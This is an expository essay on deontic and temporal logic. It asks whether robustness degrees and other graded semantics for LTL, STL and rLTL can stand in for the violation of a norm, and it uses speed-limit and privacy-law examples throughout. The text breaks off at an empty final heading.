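# Can degrees of satisfaction in temporal logic stand in for the violation of a norm?

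## What it means to break a norm, and why temporal logic struggles to say it

Deontic logic deals with what is obligatory, forbidden and permitted. Temporal logic deals with what happens over time, and engineers use it to check that hardware and software behave as intended. Researchers who work on software agents, business processes and machine learning have also tried to write laws and social rules in temporal logic, partly because good tools for checking temporal formulas already exist. This is difficult because a broken rule is still a rule, whereas a temporal formula that does not hold is merely false. One proposed remedy replaces "true" or "false" with a number that measures how nearly the behaviour satisfied the formula. It is an open question whether such a number can serve the same purpose as the idea of a violation in law and ethics.

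### Norms and violability

A norm is a rule about what an agent ought to do, ought not to do or may do, and the agent is able to break it. Traffic law has examples of each kind. On a certain town street, drivers are prohibited from exceeding 50 km/h and from hitting other road users. A driver who does hit someone has an obligation to stop. An ambulance crew on an emergency call has permission to drive faster than 50 km/h. The duty to stop comes into force because somebody has broken another rule, and logicians call such a duty a contrary-to-duty obligation.

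The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes a traditional scheme in which one of these notions is enough to define the others. If O p means "it is obligatory that p", then p is forbidden when not-p is obligatory, and p is permitted when not-p is not obligatory. Permission in this sense is the absence of a prohibition. A stronger kind of permission is an explicit exception, such as the ambulance rule, that suspends a prohibition which would otherwise apply.

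The scheme copies the logic of necessity and possibility, but whatever is necessary is true, while what is obligatory may be false, because people violate their obligations. Norms are violable, meaning that an agent can break a norm and it remains in force. The speed limit still applies to the driver who does 70 past the school at nine o'clock, both while he is breaking it and a minute later. If it had not applied to him, there would be nothing to fine him for.

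McNamara (2010), in *The Violability Puzzle*, treats violability as part of the concept of obligation, so p cannot be obligatory if it could not possibly be false. Standard deontic logic, the best-known deontic logic, conflicts with this because it makes every logical truth obligatory. A driver, for example, has an obligation either to exceed the speed limit or not to exceed it, which nobody could break. Adding the missing principle makes matters worse, because standard deontic logic also contains the rule that whatever follows logically from an obligation is itself obligatory. A logical truth follows from everything, so if anything were obligatory, logical truths would be too. The added principle rules this out, so nothing can be obligatory.

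Violability also separates norms from barriers. In their survey article for the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Alechina, Dastani and Logan distinguish two ways of getting software agents to follow a norm: regimentation, which makes violation impossible, and sanctioning, which allows it and responds afterwards. A governor that cuts the engine at 50 is regimentation, while a camera and a fine are sanctioning. McNamara and Prakken, in their *Introduction* to deontic logic, draw a similar distinction for rules about access to computer systems. They suggest that these rules are better regarded as genuine norms when the point is to detect unwanted behaviour rather than to prevent it.

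### A drive as a trace

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes traces. A trace is the sequence of states that an agent's behaviour produces, and each state comes with a list of the basic statements that are true in it. For a drive through town the statements might be *zone* (the car is on the restricted street), *slow* (its speed is at most 50), *collision* and *stop*. LTL joins such statements with the usual connectives, ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then", and with operators for time:

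- G p, "always p": p is true now and at every later state.
- F p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later state.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or at some later state, and p is true at every state before that.

G and F can each be defined in terms of the other, since p is always true exactly when not-p is never true. Obligation and permission are related in the same way, which tempted people to equate obligation with G and permission with F.

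With these operators one can write G(*zone* → *slow*), "whenever the car is on the street, it is slow", and G(*collision* → F *stop*), "after any collision the car eventually stops". The rule that after a collision the driver has to stay until she has given her details is G(*collision* → (¬*leave* U *details*)).

A formula is either true or false of a trace. A single state in which the car is on the street and not slow makes G(*zone* → *slow*) false, so a driver who is at 53 for a second while braking gets the same verdict as one who drives at 90 the whole way. Quantitative semantics such as robustness degrees distinguish the two by replacing the verdict with a signed number. But the verdict also leaves out that the limit still applied to both drivers while they were breaking it, since the formula is false of their drives just as a factual description such as "it never rained" might be.

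### The Privacy Act

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, starts from this point to object to representing norms in temporal logic. In the work he criticises, an agent's behaviour and the rules that govern it are both sets of temporal formulas, and the agent complies if the two sets are consistent with each other. He points out that norms differ from other constraints in that "violations do not result in inconsistencies".

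Some duties, such as keeping to the speed limit, bind at every moment while they are in force, and G ("always") is the natural operator for writing them. If "obligatory" is G, then "permitted" has to be F ("eventually"), because something is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory. This translation also satisfies the common axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted, since whatever is always true is also eventually true.

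Writing a ban on collisions as "there is no collision now or later" fails as soon as somebody breaks the ban. Stating that a violation has occurred means stating both that the rule is in force and that the agent is not following it. Here that gives "there is no collision now or later, and there is a collision now", which is a contradiction. A duty to stop after a collision would then depend on a condition that can never be true. Governatori met this contradiction in his first attempt to write a duty that follows a violation.

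His main exhibit is an invented Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law. The Act forbids collecting personal information (A) without a court order (C). Destroying illegally collected information before accessing it (B) excuses the collection. The Act also forbids collecting medical information (D), unless the collector has permission to collect personal information. Now suppose a firm without a court order collects both kinds, and afterwards destroys the personal information unread. It has an excuse for the personal information. It has none for the medical information, since an excuse for collecting is not a permission to collect. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, from corporate counsel to high court judges, and all of them thought the medical collection illegal. (He calls this a "pseudo empirical" check, which seems fair.)

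To formalise the Act he introduced a special operator for prohibitions with a remedy. It is true of a trace if the agent never does the forbidden thing, or does it and makes amends later. After some repairs to accommodate exceptions he arrived at four formulas:

1. If there is no court order, the firm never collects personal information, or it does and later destroys it.
2. C → F A: if there is a court order, the firm eventually collects personal information.
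3. G ¬A → G ¬D: if the firm never collects personal information, it never collects medical information.
4. F A → F D: if the firm eventually collects personal information, it eventually collects medical information.

The firm's trace satisfies all the formulas. The firm destroyed the personal information, so the prohibition with a remedy holds. There was no court order, so C → F A is true by default. The firm collected both kinds of information, so F A → F D is true. The problem is G ¬A → G ¬D, where "collecting personal information is forbidden" has become "the firm never collects personal information". The firm did collect some, so by breaking that rule it escapes the ban on collecting medical information. The formulas classify as compliant a trace that every lawyer Governatori asked considered illegal. Governatori and Hashmi (2015), in *No Time for Compliance*, applied the same objection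 to temporal-logic tools for checking business processes.

### The reply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault in the example lies in the translation rather than the logic, because permission to do A does not mean that A will eventually happen. They are right about that, and the formulas give the wrong result even when nobody has done anything wrong. If a firm obtains a court order and never uses it, C → F A is false, so the firm counts as a lawbreaker for not doing something it was only permitted to do.

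Their alternative gives up on translating "obligatory" and "permitted" word by word. It sorts traces instead:

| Class | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)) | At every moment there is a court order, or the firm collects nothing |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G(¬C ∧ A → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D) | The firm illegally collects personal information at least once, always makes amends, and never illegally collects medical information |
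| Violating | F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))) | At some moment without a court order the firm collects medical information, or collects personal information and never makes amends |

Every trace falls into exactly one class, and the troublesome one counts as a violation, as the lawyers wanted. When the same three authors restated the argument in the Journal of Applied Logics, they described weak compliance as a small violation that would deserve a small sanction. So even this two-valued treatment contains the beginnings of a scale of severity.

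Governatori had conceded before the reply that his example defeats only one formalisation, and that one could always collect the lawful traces and write formulas to fit them. He objected that somebody must first work out, outside the logic, which norms hold and when. The formulas in the table support his objection. The Act makes medical collection depend on whether personal collection is permitted. Three people read the Act and saw that a court order is its only source of permission, so they wrote the formulas in terms of C and left permission out. Suppose parliament added a second ground for collecting personal information, such as the consent of the person concerned. Under the Act the ban on collecting medical information would loosen automatically, but in LTL somebody would have to notice the connection and rewrite all three formulas. LTL can therefore sort traces by a body of norms, provided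 that somebody has already reasoned about the permissions outside the logic.

### An operator and a description

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two sides had been arguing about different things. One question is whether LTL can express an operator that means "obligatory", and the other is whether an LTL formula can describe the traces on which nobody breaks the obligation. They prove that no such operator can exist, but they defend using formulas to describe those traces, within limits.

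Under their definitions, a state violates the obligation that p when q if q is true there and p is not. A trace violates the obligation if it contains such a state, and otherwise complies. Nobody can violate a permission, so every trace complies with every permission. If an ambulance crew may exceed 50, for example, it complies with that permission whether it drives fast or slow.

Suppose some LTL formula Ob(p, q) means "p is obligatory when q" and is true of exactly the traces that comply.

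1. Take an obligation that at least one trace complies with. The speed limit will do, with a drive at a steady 48. By assumption Ob(*slow*, *zone*) is true of this drive.
2. Since Ob means "obligatory", its negation, ¬Ob(*slow*, *zone*), means that being slow in the zone is not obligatory. In other words, the driver may exceed 50.
3. That is a permission. Nobody can violate it, so the drive at 48 complies with it as well.
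4. Truth and compliance go together, so ¬Ob(*slow*, *zone*) is true of the drive.
5. The same trace now makes a formula and its negation true, which is impossible.

The only further premise is that somebody can comply with something. The contradiction arises because compliance and truth behave differently under negation. A trace makes exactly one of a formula and its negation true, but it can comply with both a norm and the norm's negation, each taken separately.

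The fourth step is the most open to objection. The proof assumed a tie between truth and compliance for obligations, and this step extends it to a permission. But if one rejects the extension, ¬Ob(*slow*, *zone*) is true of exactly the drives that break the limit, and it amounts to F(*zone* ∧ ¬*slow*), "at some point the car speeds on this street". That formula reports an offence rather than permitting one, so the operator fails at negation either way and the conclusion stands. The proof needs only that formulas are true or false of single traces and that negation swaps the two. It does not depend on G, F or U, so a richer temporal logic of the same kind would have the same problem.

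Temporal logic can still express a compliance specification, a formula that is true of exactly the traces that comply. For a single obligation that p when q, the formula is G(q → p). G(*zone* → *slow*) is therefore a correct description of law-abiding drives, but it is not the speed limit itself. Exceptions go into the condition, so G((*zone* ∧ ¬*emergency*) → *slow*) remains true when an ambulance speeds through the zone in an emergency.

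For a large body of norms this is tedious to do by hand, so Neufeld and colleagues give an algorithm. It goes through every combination of basic statements that could hold in a state, and uses a theorem prover for a deontic logic to check whether some obligation would be in force there and unfulfilled. The resulting formula requires the trace to avoid all such states. A further step deals with norms about actions. The number of combinations doubles with each new statement, though the algorithm has to run only once. This meets part of Governatori's complaint, because no human has to work out the lawful traces. The approach is otherwise consistent with his view, since a deontic logic does the normative reasoning and LTL expresses the result.

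They tried the method on a small game in which a merchant crosses a forest gathering wood and ore, and may pick up wood only if it carries none. The best route that obeyed the generated formula matched the route of an agent that a deontic reasoner supervised directly. The researchers picked the routes for the formulas by hand because the enforcement software was still under development, so the match is evidence that the formula describes the right behaviour, but little evidence that a learning agent would follow it. A stricter rule about felling trees produced a formula that was too broad: when wood already lay on the ground, it could prohibit merely walking from a tree to the wood beside it. Contrary-to-duty obligations caused more serious problems.

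*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) still holds that no LTL formula faithfully models an obligation. It uses violation specifications, such as F(*zone* ∧ ¬*slow*), and attaches a numerical penalty to each. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) had already penalised violations instead of rewarding compliance. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when the logician Anderson defined p as obligatory if the absence of p necessarily implies a violation. McNamara and Prakken credit this approach with highlighting that norms can be violated.

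Violability comes up again in the 2026 work, as the problem of recording repeated violations. A driver can break a speed limit several times while it remains in force, but once F(*zone* ∧ ¬*slow*) is true of a drive it stays true, and a second offence does not change its value. The 2026 work therefore resets the automaton that monitors the formula after each violation, so that it can register the next one. The reset represents the norm's persistence, which the formula itself does not express.

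### What a graded substitute has to do

A number may capture more of an obligation's meaning than a true-or-false formula can. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes to convert each norm into a function that returns a real-valued degree of compliance, which a controller can then use for continuous adjustment. It claims that existing deontic frameworks offer no such conversion. The appeal is that such a function could give the drivers at 53 and at 90 different scores.

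Deviation is how far measured behaviour lies from satisfying a formula, in the units of the measure (3 km/h for one driver, 40 km/h for the other). It is distinct from seriousness, which is how wrong a violation is by moral or legal standards. If degrees of satisfaction are to stand in for violations, it is reasonable to expect them to meet the following conditions.

1. They must tell violation from compliance. For any drive, the number has to settle whether the driver broke the limit, including when one car does 49.9 and another 50.1.
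2. They must rank violations by seriousness. If the law treats 90 past a school as worse than 53 on an empty street, the numbers have to come out in that order. The same goes for violations of different norms, as when one driver speeds and another leaves the scene of a collision.
3. They must leave the norm in force. The limit binds the driver during the offence and after it, and a second offence has to count as a second offence.
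4. They must support permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations. The ambulance crew has to be able to use its permission or ignore it without fault, and a collision has to bring the duty to stop into force. Full compliance may be impossible, as *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) observes, and an agent in that position still needs to know what it ought to do.
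5. They must resist trade-offs. A driver cannot make up for hitting a pedestrian by keeping well below the limit for the rest of the year. The strictest form of this demand is a lexicographic order, a ranking in which no gain on a lower-priority rule can make up for any loss on a higher one. Neufeld and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, consider that too strict for environments where some risk to the highest rule is unavoidable, because the agent may then neglect every other rule to reduce the risk slightly. They prefer a "fuzzy" priority, under which a large improvement on a lower rule can outweigh a marginal loss on a higher one.

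## Measuring a violation by its distance from compliance

Degrees of satisfaction come from engineering, where sensors are noisy, simulations round their numbers and many constants in a model are guesses. True-or-false verdicts suit that setting badly. They treat the drivers at 53 and at 90 alike, and Donzé and Maler point out in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* that deadlines raise the same problem. The requirement is false whether an event comes a moment late, hours late or never.

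Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, give the example of a requirement that a value which drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals satisfy it, but one does so by such a small margin that a little random noise makes it fail. Fainekos and Pappas devised a number to distinguish such signals, and we can also use it to distinguish one violation from another.

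### The nearest lawful drive

We can treat every speed log that a drive through town could produce as a point in a space, which a speed limit of 50 km/h divides into lawful and unlawful logs. The distance between two logs is the largest difference between their speeds at any moment, so two drives that match except for one second, when one car does 48 and the other 53, are 5 km/h apart. Fainekos and Pappas define the robustness degree as the distance from a log to the nearest log on the other side of the divide, positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails. A drive that peaks at 53 is 3 km/h from the nearest lawful drive, so its degree is −3. For a violation, the size of the degree is therefore the smallest change in behaviour that would have kept the rule, which is useful to know about an offence.

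Fainekos and Pappas had already found in earlier work that the exact distance is hard to compute, so they compute what they call an estimate from the structure of the formula. The estimate can understate the distance but never overstates it. A duty either to exceed 50 or not to exceed it cannot be violated, so the exact distance to a violation is infinite, but the estimate for a driver at 48 is 2. Later work often calls the estimate the robustness degree as well, or just robustness.

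They worked in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators of LTL. Donzé and Maler carried the idea over to signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković had introduced in 2004. The basic statements of STL, called predicates, compare real-valued signals with thresholds. Where LTL has *slow*, STL has 50 − v ≥ 0, with v the speed in km/h. An operator can carry an interval I, so F with the interval [0, 10] means "at some point in the next ten seconds". The robustness degree ρ at time t follows from these rules:

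- For a predicate f ≥ 0, ρ is the value of f at t. For the speed limit this is 50 − v(t).
- For ¬φ, ρ is −ρ(φ).
- For φ ∧ ψ, ρ is the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).
- For φ ∨ ψ, ρ is the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).
- For G φ, ρ is the infimum of ρ(φ) over the interval, in practice its lowest value.
- For F φ, ρ is the supremum of ρ(φ) over the interval, in practice its highest value.
- For φ U ψ, take each moment in the interval at which ψ might come true, and find the smaller of ρ(ψ) at that moment and the lowest ρ(φ) before it. The largest of these results is ρ.

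Only the rule for predicates is new. Donzé and Maler observe that the other rules already compute ordinary truth values if "true" is written as 1 and "false" as −1. "And" takes the lower of its two parts' values, and "always" applies "and" across every moment.

For the speed limit, G(50 − v ≥ 0), the rules give a score of 50 minus the top speed. A driver who holds a steady 48 scores +2, the driver who touches 53 while braking scores −3, and the driver who does 90 scores −40. A duty to slow to 5 km/h within ten seconds is written F(5 − v ≥ 0) with the interval [0, 10]. A driver who slows only to 12 in that time scores −7.

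### What the sign guarantees

A quantitative semantics is sound if a positive number means that the formula holds and a negative number means that it fails. The min/max rules are sound, which can be proved by induction on the structure of the formula. For conjunction, for example, the smaller of two numbers is positive exactly when both are. With a limit of 50, a car at 49.9 scores +0.1 and a car at 50.1 scores −0.1, so the sign separates compliance from violation however small the difference from the limit.

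The exception is a score of zero, which Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues describe as ambiguous in *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*. Donzé and Maler count zero as satisfied. If the limit is 50 and a driver does exactly 50, their convention correctly counts the statement that she kept to the limit as true. But the statement that she broke the limit also scores zero, so the convention wrongly counts that as true too.

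Donzé and Maler show that if a trace has robustness r, every trace whose predicate values differ from its own by less than the size of r at each moment gets the same verdict. Suppose a speed camera is accurate to within 3 km/h. A measured score of −5 then proves an offence, because every drive within 3 km/h of the recorded one is also unlawful, but a score of −2 doesn't, because the driver may have been within the limit.

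The guarantee covers changes in the value of the predicate, which match changes in speed only because the formula subtracts speed from 50. If the same limit is written as 2500 − v² ≥ 0, a steady 48 km/h scores 196, although the driver is still only 2 km/h below the limit. Fainekos and Pappas avoid this by defining the value of a basic statement as the signal's own distance from the boundary between true and false. The guarantee also covers only changes in value at each moment, not delays. A signal that meets its deadline at the last instant can score well above zero and still fail if it arrives slightly later.

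Fainekos and Pappas also use the margin to rule out violations that a machine monitoring a norm could miss between samples. Suppose a car cannot gain more than 10 km/h in a second and its computer logs the speed once a second. If the logged speeds score more than +10, the car cannot have broken the limit between two readings.

Soundness constrains only the sign of a score, however, so a sound score need not measure distance. The testing tool Breach offers a semantics in which every true predicate scores 100 and every false one −100, and Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues list it as sound. They also list the semantics of TeLEx, a tool that learns formulas from examples of good behaviour and is designed to give higher scores to traces that only just satisfy a formula.

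### Monitoring, testing and steering

Software can compute the degree while a system is running, by doing little more than comparing numbers. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a library that turns STL formulas into monitors for robots and other machines. In its opening example, a controlled signal must stay at or below 1.1. One run scores +0.048, its narrowest margin below the threshold, and another scores −0.198, its largest overshoot. Duties with a deadline cannot have a final score until the deadline has passed, so the library rewrites them in terms of the past and reports the score with a delay.

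A number can also be minimised or maximised. To find design faults, engineers search for an input that pushes the robustness of the system's behaviour below zero. For a self-driving car, they could look for the traffic situation in which it comes closest to breaking the limit, and then for a slightly worse one. True-or-false verdicts can't guide this search because they don't distinguish one lawful drive from another. Engineers who design controllers look instead for the behaviour with the highest robustness. Varnai and Dimarogonas, in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, use robustness as a reward in reinforcement learning, so an agent that breaks a rule gets a better score for breaking it by less.

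The case for robustness degrees is that a controller can try to improve the same number whose sign determines whether it broke the rule. A car that tracks its score can also detect a drop from +8 to +1 and brake while it is still complying.

### An hour at 51 and a second at 70

The robustness of the speed limit is 50 minus the top speed, so nothing else about the drive affects it. An hour at 51 scores −1, while one second at 70 scores −20, the same as an hour at 70.

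Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, object that the usual semantics fails to distinguish one isolated glitch from repeated and more severe violations. This is not a defect for the original purpose, which is to tell an engineer how much noise would change the verdict. For a rule of the form "always", the worst moment determines that amount. But someone grading offences needs to know more than how bad the worst moment was.

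Taking the minimum loses just as much information when there are several rules. Suppose a driver breaks one street's limit by 20 km/h and another's by 5. Her score for obeying both limits is −20. If she then obeys the limit on the second street, her score is still −20. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem, because a learning agent in her position gets no reward for correcting the smaller of its two violations.

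### Kilometres per hour and metres

Scores for different norms are even harder to compare, because each score is in the unit of its signal. Suppose one driver exceeds the limit by 18 km/h and another overruns a stop line by 10 metres. Their scores are −18 and −10, so the speeding is the larger violation. If speed is measured in metres per second instead, the scores are −5 and −10, and the overrun becomes the larger violation, although neither driver's behaviour has changed. When one driver commits both offences, her score is the minimum of the two, so it reflects her speeding if speed is measured in km/h and her overrun if it is measured in m/s.

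Changing the unit never changes a score's sign, so each driver remains an offender. But even in a fixed unit, the size of the score depends on how the limit is written. The formula 100 − 2v ≥ 0 expresses the same limit as 50 − v ≥ 0 but doubles every score. Engineers run into this "scale problem" when they test a system against several requirements at once, and Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues report that some have used tree search to get around it.

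Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, rescale every signal to run from −1 to 1 before scoring it. The score then has no unit, and in their version an excess counts as a fraction of the signal's whole range. If speeds run from 0 to 180 km/h, the speeding driver scores −18/180, or −0.1. The overrun scores −0.2 if positions run over 50 metres and −0.05 if they run over 200, so which violation ranks as worse depends on how much road the designer includes. Someone still has to choose an exchange rate between speed and distance, though rescaling perhaps makes that choice less arbitrary than picking a unit.

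Units also mix within a single norm if the norm has a condition. "If p then q" means "not p, or q", and the rule for "or" takes the larger score. For example, a norm limits speed to 50 km/h inside a restricted zone, and a driver clips the corner of the zone at 90 km/h, going no more than 3 metres inside it. Being outside the zone scores −3 (in metres) and keeping to the limit scores −40 (in km/h), so her violation scores −3. By this measure, the nearest lawful drive is one that misses the zone.

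Yamaguchi and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system must grant any request that reaches a threshold. If the request is 1 unit above its threshold and the grant is 2 units short, the violation scores −1, because the smallest change that would have satisfied the rule is a weaker request. Their library supports a variant of STL that holds the inputs fixed and scores only the system's response, which gives −2. Under this variant, the driver in the zone scores −40 if position is treated as an input.

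### Measuring time as well

Most proposed repairs to the min/max rules try to make duration count. Donzé and Maler themselves introduced one, called time robustness. The time robustness of a basic statement is how long its truth value stays the same, looking forwards or backwards from a given moment, with a minus sign if the statement is false. The rules for the other operators don't change. If we look forwards, the statement "at most 50" is false from the moment a driver passes 50 until she slows down, so her score is minus the length of her longest spell of speeding. One second at 70 scores −1 and an hour at 70 scores −3600. But an hour at 51 also scores −3600, and ten separate one-second spells of speeding score the same as one.

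In *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications*, Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) study two measures and show that both are sound. One is closely related to this measure and allows each basic statement to shift in time by its own amount. The other is simpler and shifts the whole formula's truth value at once.

Donzé and Maler also combine speed and time. Their method fixes a level, such as 10 km/h over the limit, and measures how long the driver stayed above it. Doing this for every level gives a profile of the offence. An hour at 70 has a worse profile than either a second at 70 or an hour at 51. Those last two cannot be ranked against each other, because the second at 70 is worse in speed, the hour at 51 is worse in time, and the logic does not define how to weigh seconds against km/h.

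Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016), in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness*, replace the minimum in the rule for G with the mean over all moments, so that every moment affects the degree of satisfaction, not just the worst one. They did this to reduce computing time. With a simplified form of the average and a formula that contains no "or", the controller's task becomes a convex quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

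Suppose a driver under a 50 km/h limit spends nine seconds at 40 km/h and one at 90. Each second at 40 contributes +10 and the second at 90 contributes −40, so the mean is (90 − 40)/10 = +5. The score is positive even though the driver exceeded the limit by 40 km/h. Lindemann and Dimarogonas acknowledge that a positive average does not imply satisfaction, and they add constraints to their controller to compensate. Without such constraints, four seconds at 40 offset each second at 90, which is odd because the driver had to stay below 50 in those four seconds anyway.

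Mehdipour and colleagues found a way to average without losing soundness. If a trace keeps the rule at every moment, they combine the scores with a geometric mean. If it breaks the rule at any moment, they set the positive scores to zero and average over the whole drive, so lawful seconds cannot cancel unlawful ones. If we ignore their rescaling of signals, the same ten seconds score −4. Lawful seconds still dilute the violation, however. One second at 90 scores −4 in a ten-second drive and about −0.01 in an hour-long drive, though the score never reaches zero.

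The measures give conflicting results for the three drives described earlier. In the following table, each drive lasts two hours, the car travels at 40 whenever the driver is not speeding, and the averages use one reading per second.

| Measure | An hour at 51 | A second at 70 | An hour at 70 | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness degree (km/h) | −1 | −20 | −20 | Yes |
| Time robustness (seconds) | −3600 | −1 | −3600 | Yes |
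| Plain average (km/h) | +4.5 | +9.996 | −5 | No |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean, before rescaling (km/h) | −0.5 | −0.003 | −10 | Yes |

Under the arithmetic-geometric mean, an hour at 51 is 180 times as bad as a second at 70, but under the ordinary robustness degree, the second at 70 is 20 times as bad. Both measures are sound, so soundness is no reason to prefer either. Whether either ranking matches the seriousness of the offences is a separate question.

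Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues offer a general test for such proposals. They split each score into a positive and a negative part. For "and" or "always", the positive part may exceed zero only if it does so for every component. For "or" or "eventually", it may exceed zero only if it does so for at least one. Corresponding conditions apply to the negative part, and any semantics that meets all the conditions is sound. Plain averaging fails the test because good moments can make the average positive even when a bad one is present. "Smooth cumulative robustness", which replaces maximum and minimum with smooth approximations so that optimisers can follow gradients, also fails. The smooth maximum of a negative number and zero is slightly above zero, so moments of failure get small positive values, which add up over time for "eventually".

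Some tension of this kind is unavoidable. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no rule for "and" can be sound, smooth and idempotent, meaning that two equal scores combine into the same score. Suppose one norm scores exactly zero and the other is positive. Soundness requires the combined score to change sign when the first score does, so it must be zero here, however large the second score is. If both scores start at zero, raising only one therefore leaves the combined score at zero. If the rule is smooth, raising both by the same tiny amount also leaves it at zero, to a first approximation. But idempotence requires it to rise by that amount. They settle for a rule that is sound, rewards partial progress and may fail to be smooth only where scores tie for lowest.

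### Rewriting the rule, or keeping two numbers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues extend STL instead of averaging scores. They add a cumulative-time operator, which is true when a condition holds for at least a given total time within an interval, whether or not that time is continuous. Their main example comes from an IEEE standard for connecting small power sources to the electricity grid. Within any minute, the voltage may exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total, 1.4 times for 3 milliseconds and 1.3 times for 16 milliseconds. It may never exceed twice the nominal peak. A traffic law could likewise allow at most ten seconds above 50 in any hour, at most two seconds above 60, and none above 70.

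They prove that robustness remains sound for the extended language. But the operator accounts for duration by changing the norm. Under the imagined traffic law, a driver who spends five seconds at 55 has not committed an offence. This suits a legislator who can specify in advance how much excess to tolerate, but it is less useful for grading breaches of the existing limit, unless one sets a series of such tolerances and counts how many the driver has exceeded.

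In *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, Schön and Lindemann (2026) measure robustness by the combinations of disturbances in value and timing that a trace can tolerate, rather than by a single number. Suppose a limit of 50 km/h takes effect at eight o'clock, and a driver who is losing 5 km/h every second is down to 40 at that moment. She would still comply if her speed were 10 km/h higher throughout, or if she had braked two seconds later, but not if both were true. If she had braked one second later, she could tolerate only an extra 5 km/h. The measure is the set of the largest combinations she can tolerate: 10 km/h with no delay, 5 km/h with one second, 0 km/h with two seconds, and those in between. Schön and Lindemann show that this measure is sound, and it doesn't require deciding how many km/h a second is worth. However, it distinguishes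 only between traces that comply. A trace that breaks the rule fails even without a disturbance, so the set is empty whether the driver spends an hour at 51 or at 70.

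## Measuring a violation by how much of the requirement was met

Many rules have no natural unit for measuring a violation. After a collision, for example, a driver either stops or drives on, and no threshold in km/h or metres separates the two. One can still ask how much of a requirement an agent met. A tenant who pays the rent in eleven months out of twelve has broken the lease but kept most of it, and on this view a measure of violation should give him credit for the part he kept.

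### Five truth values

Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, grade violations without any units. Their logic, rLTL, has the same formulas as LTL, and its basic statements are still either true or false, but a formula can take one of five truth values instead of two. The designer supplies no penalties or weights, because the grades depend only on the pattern of successes and failures over time.

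In rLTL, the value of "always p" is a string of four digits, which record whether the trace satisfies G p, F G p ("from some point on, always p"), G F p ("p again and again, without end") and F p. Each formula is weaker than the one before it, so every digit after a 1 is also a 1, and only five strings are possible. "Always p" holds if the string is 1111, and the other four strings represent different ways for it to fail. Like LTL, rLTL assumes that traces go on for ever, so the drivers in the following table never leave the restricted street.

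| Value of "always slow" | How often the driver is slow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | Always | She never exceeds 50 |
| 0111 | All but finitely many times | She speeds in her first week and never again |
| 0011 | Infinitely often, and also fails infinitely often | She speeds every Friday for ever |
| 0001 | At least once, but only finitely many times | She obeys for a year and speeds ever after |
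| 0000 | Never | She speeds the whole time |

The value 1111 means that the driver kept the rule, and the other four are what Tabuada and Neider call "shades of *false*". If "always slow" has any of these four lower values, its negation has the value 1111, so "not always slow" is fully true even of a driver who sped only in her first week. Negating twice reduces the five values to two, true and false. The logic therefore separates violation from compliance, with no ambiguous value like the zero of STL robustness.

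The grades also match the distinction lawyers draw between a lapse that is over and an offence that continues. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2018) adds deadlines. Suppose a company must file a report at least every 30 days. It gets 0111 if it files late for a while and then always files on time, 0011 if it keeps filing forever but is late again and again, 0001 if it files at least once but eventually stops, and 0000 if it never files. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) extends the same five values to probabilistic logics.

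### A limited excuse

Tabuada and Neider designed rLTL for specifications of the form "if the environment behaves, the system behaves". An example is the requirement that if other cars always keep to their lanes, an automated car always keeps its distance. In LTL, if another car leaves its lane even once, the premise is false and the whole conditional is true, so the automated car meets the requirement even if it never keeps its distance.

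The implication in rLTL compares grades. If the conclusion's value is at least as high as the premise's, the implication has the value 1111. Otherwise it has the value of the conclusion. After one swerve the premise has the value 0111, so the implication still has the value 1111 if the car fails to keep its distance only finitely often. If the car tailgates every day for ever, the implication drops to 0011, which means that the car also keeps its distance infinitely often. This implication can make rLTL stricter than LTL. Tabuada and Neider had claimed that the first digit always gives the LTL verdict, but Mascle, Neider and colleagues, in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, correct this claim for formulas that contain implications.

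rLTL closes only part of the loophole in Governatori's Privacy Act, where the formula G ¬A → G ¬D let a firm escape the ban on collecting medical information by breaking the ban on collecting personal information. If a firm collects personal information once, the premise has the value 0111, and the formula falls short of 1111 if the firm collects medical information every month for ever. But Governatori's firm collected each kind of information once, so the premise and conclusion both have the value 0111 and the implication has the value 1111. The formula therefore still allows the medical collection that every lawyer thought illegal. A mild breach of one rule excuses a mild breach of the other, which is what an engineer wants when somebody else commits the first breach, but is the wrong result when the same firm commits both.

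### One failure or a million

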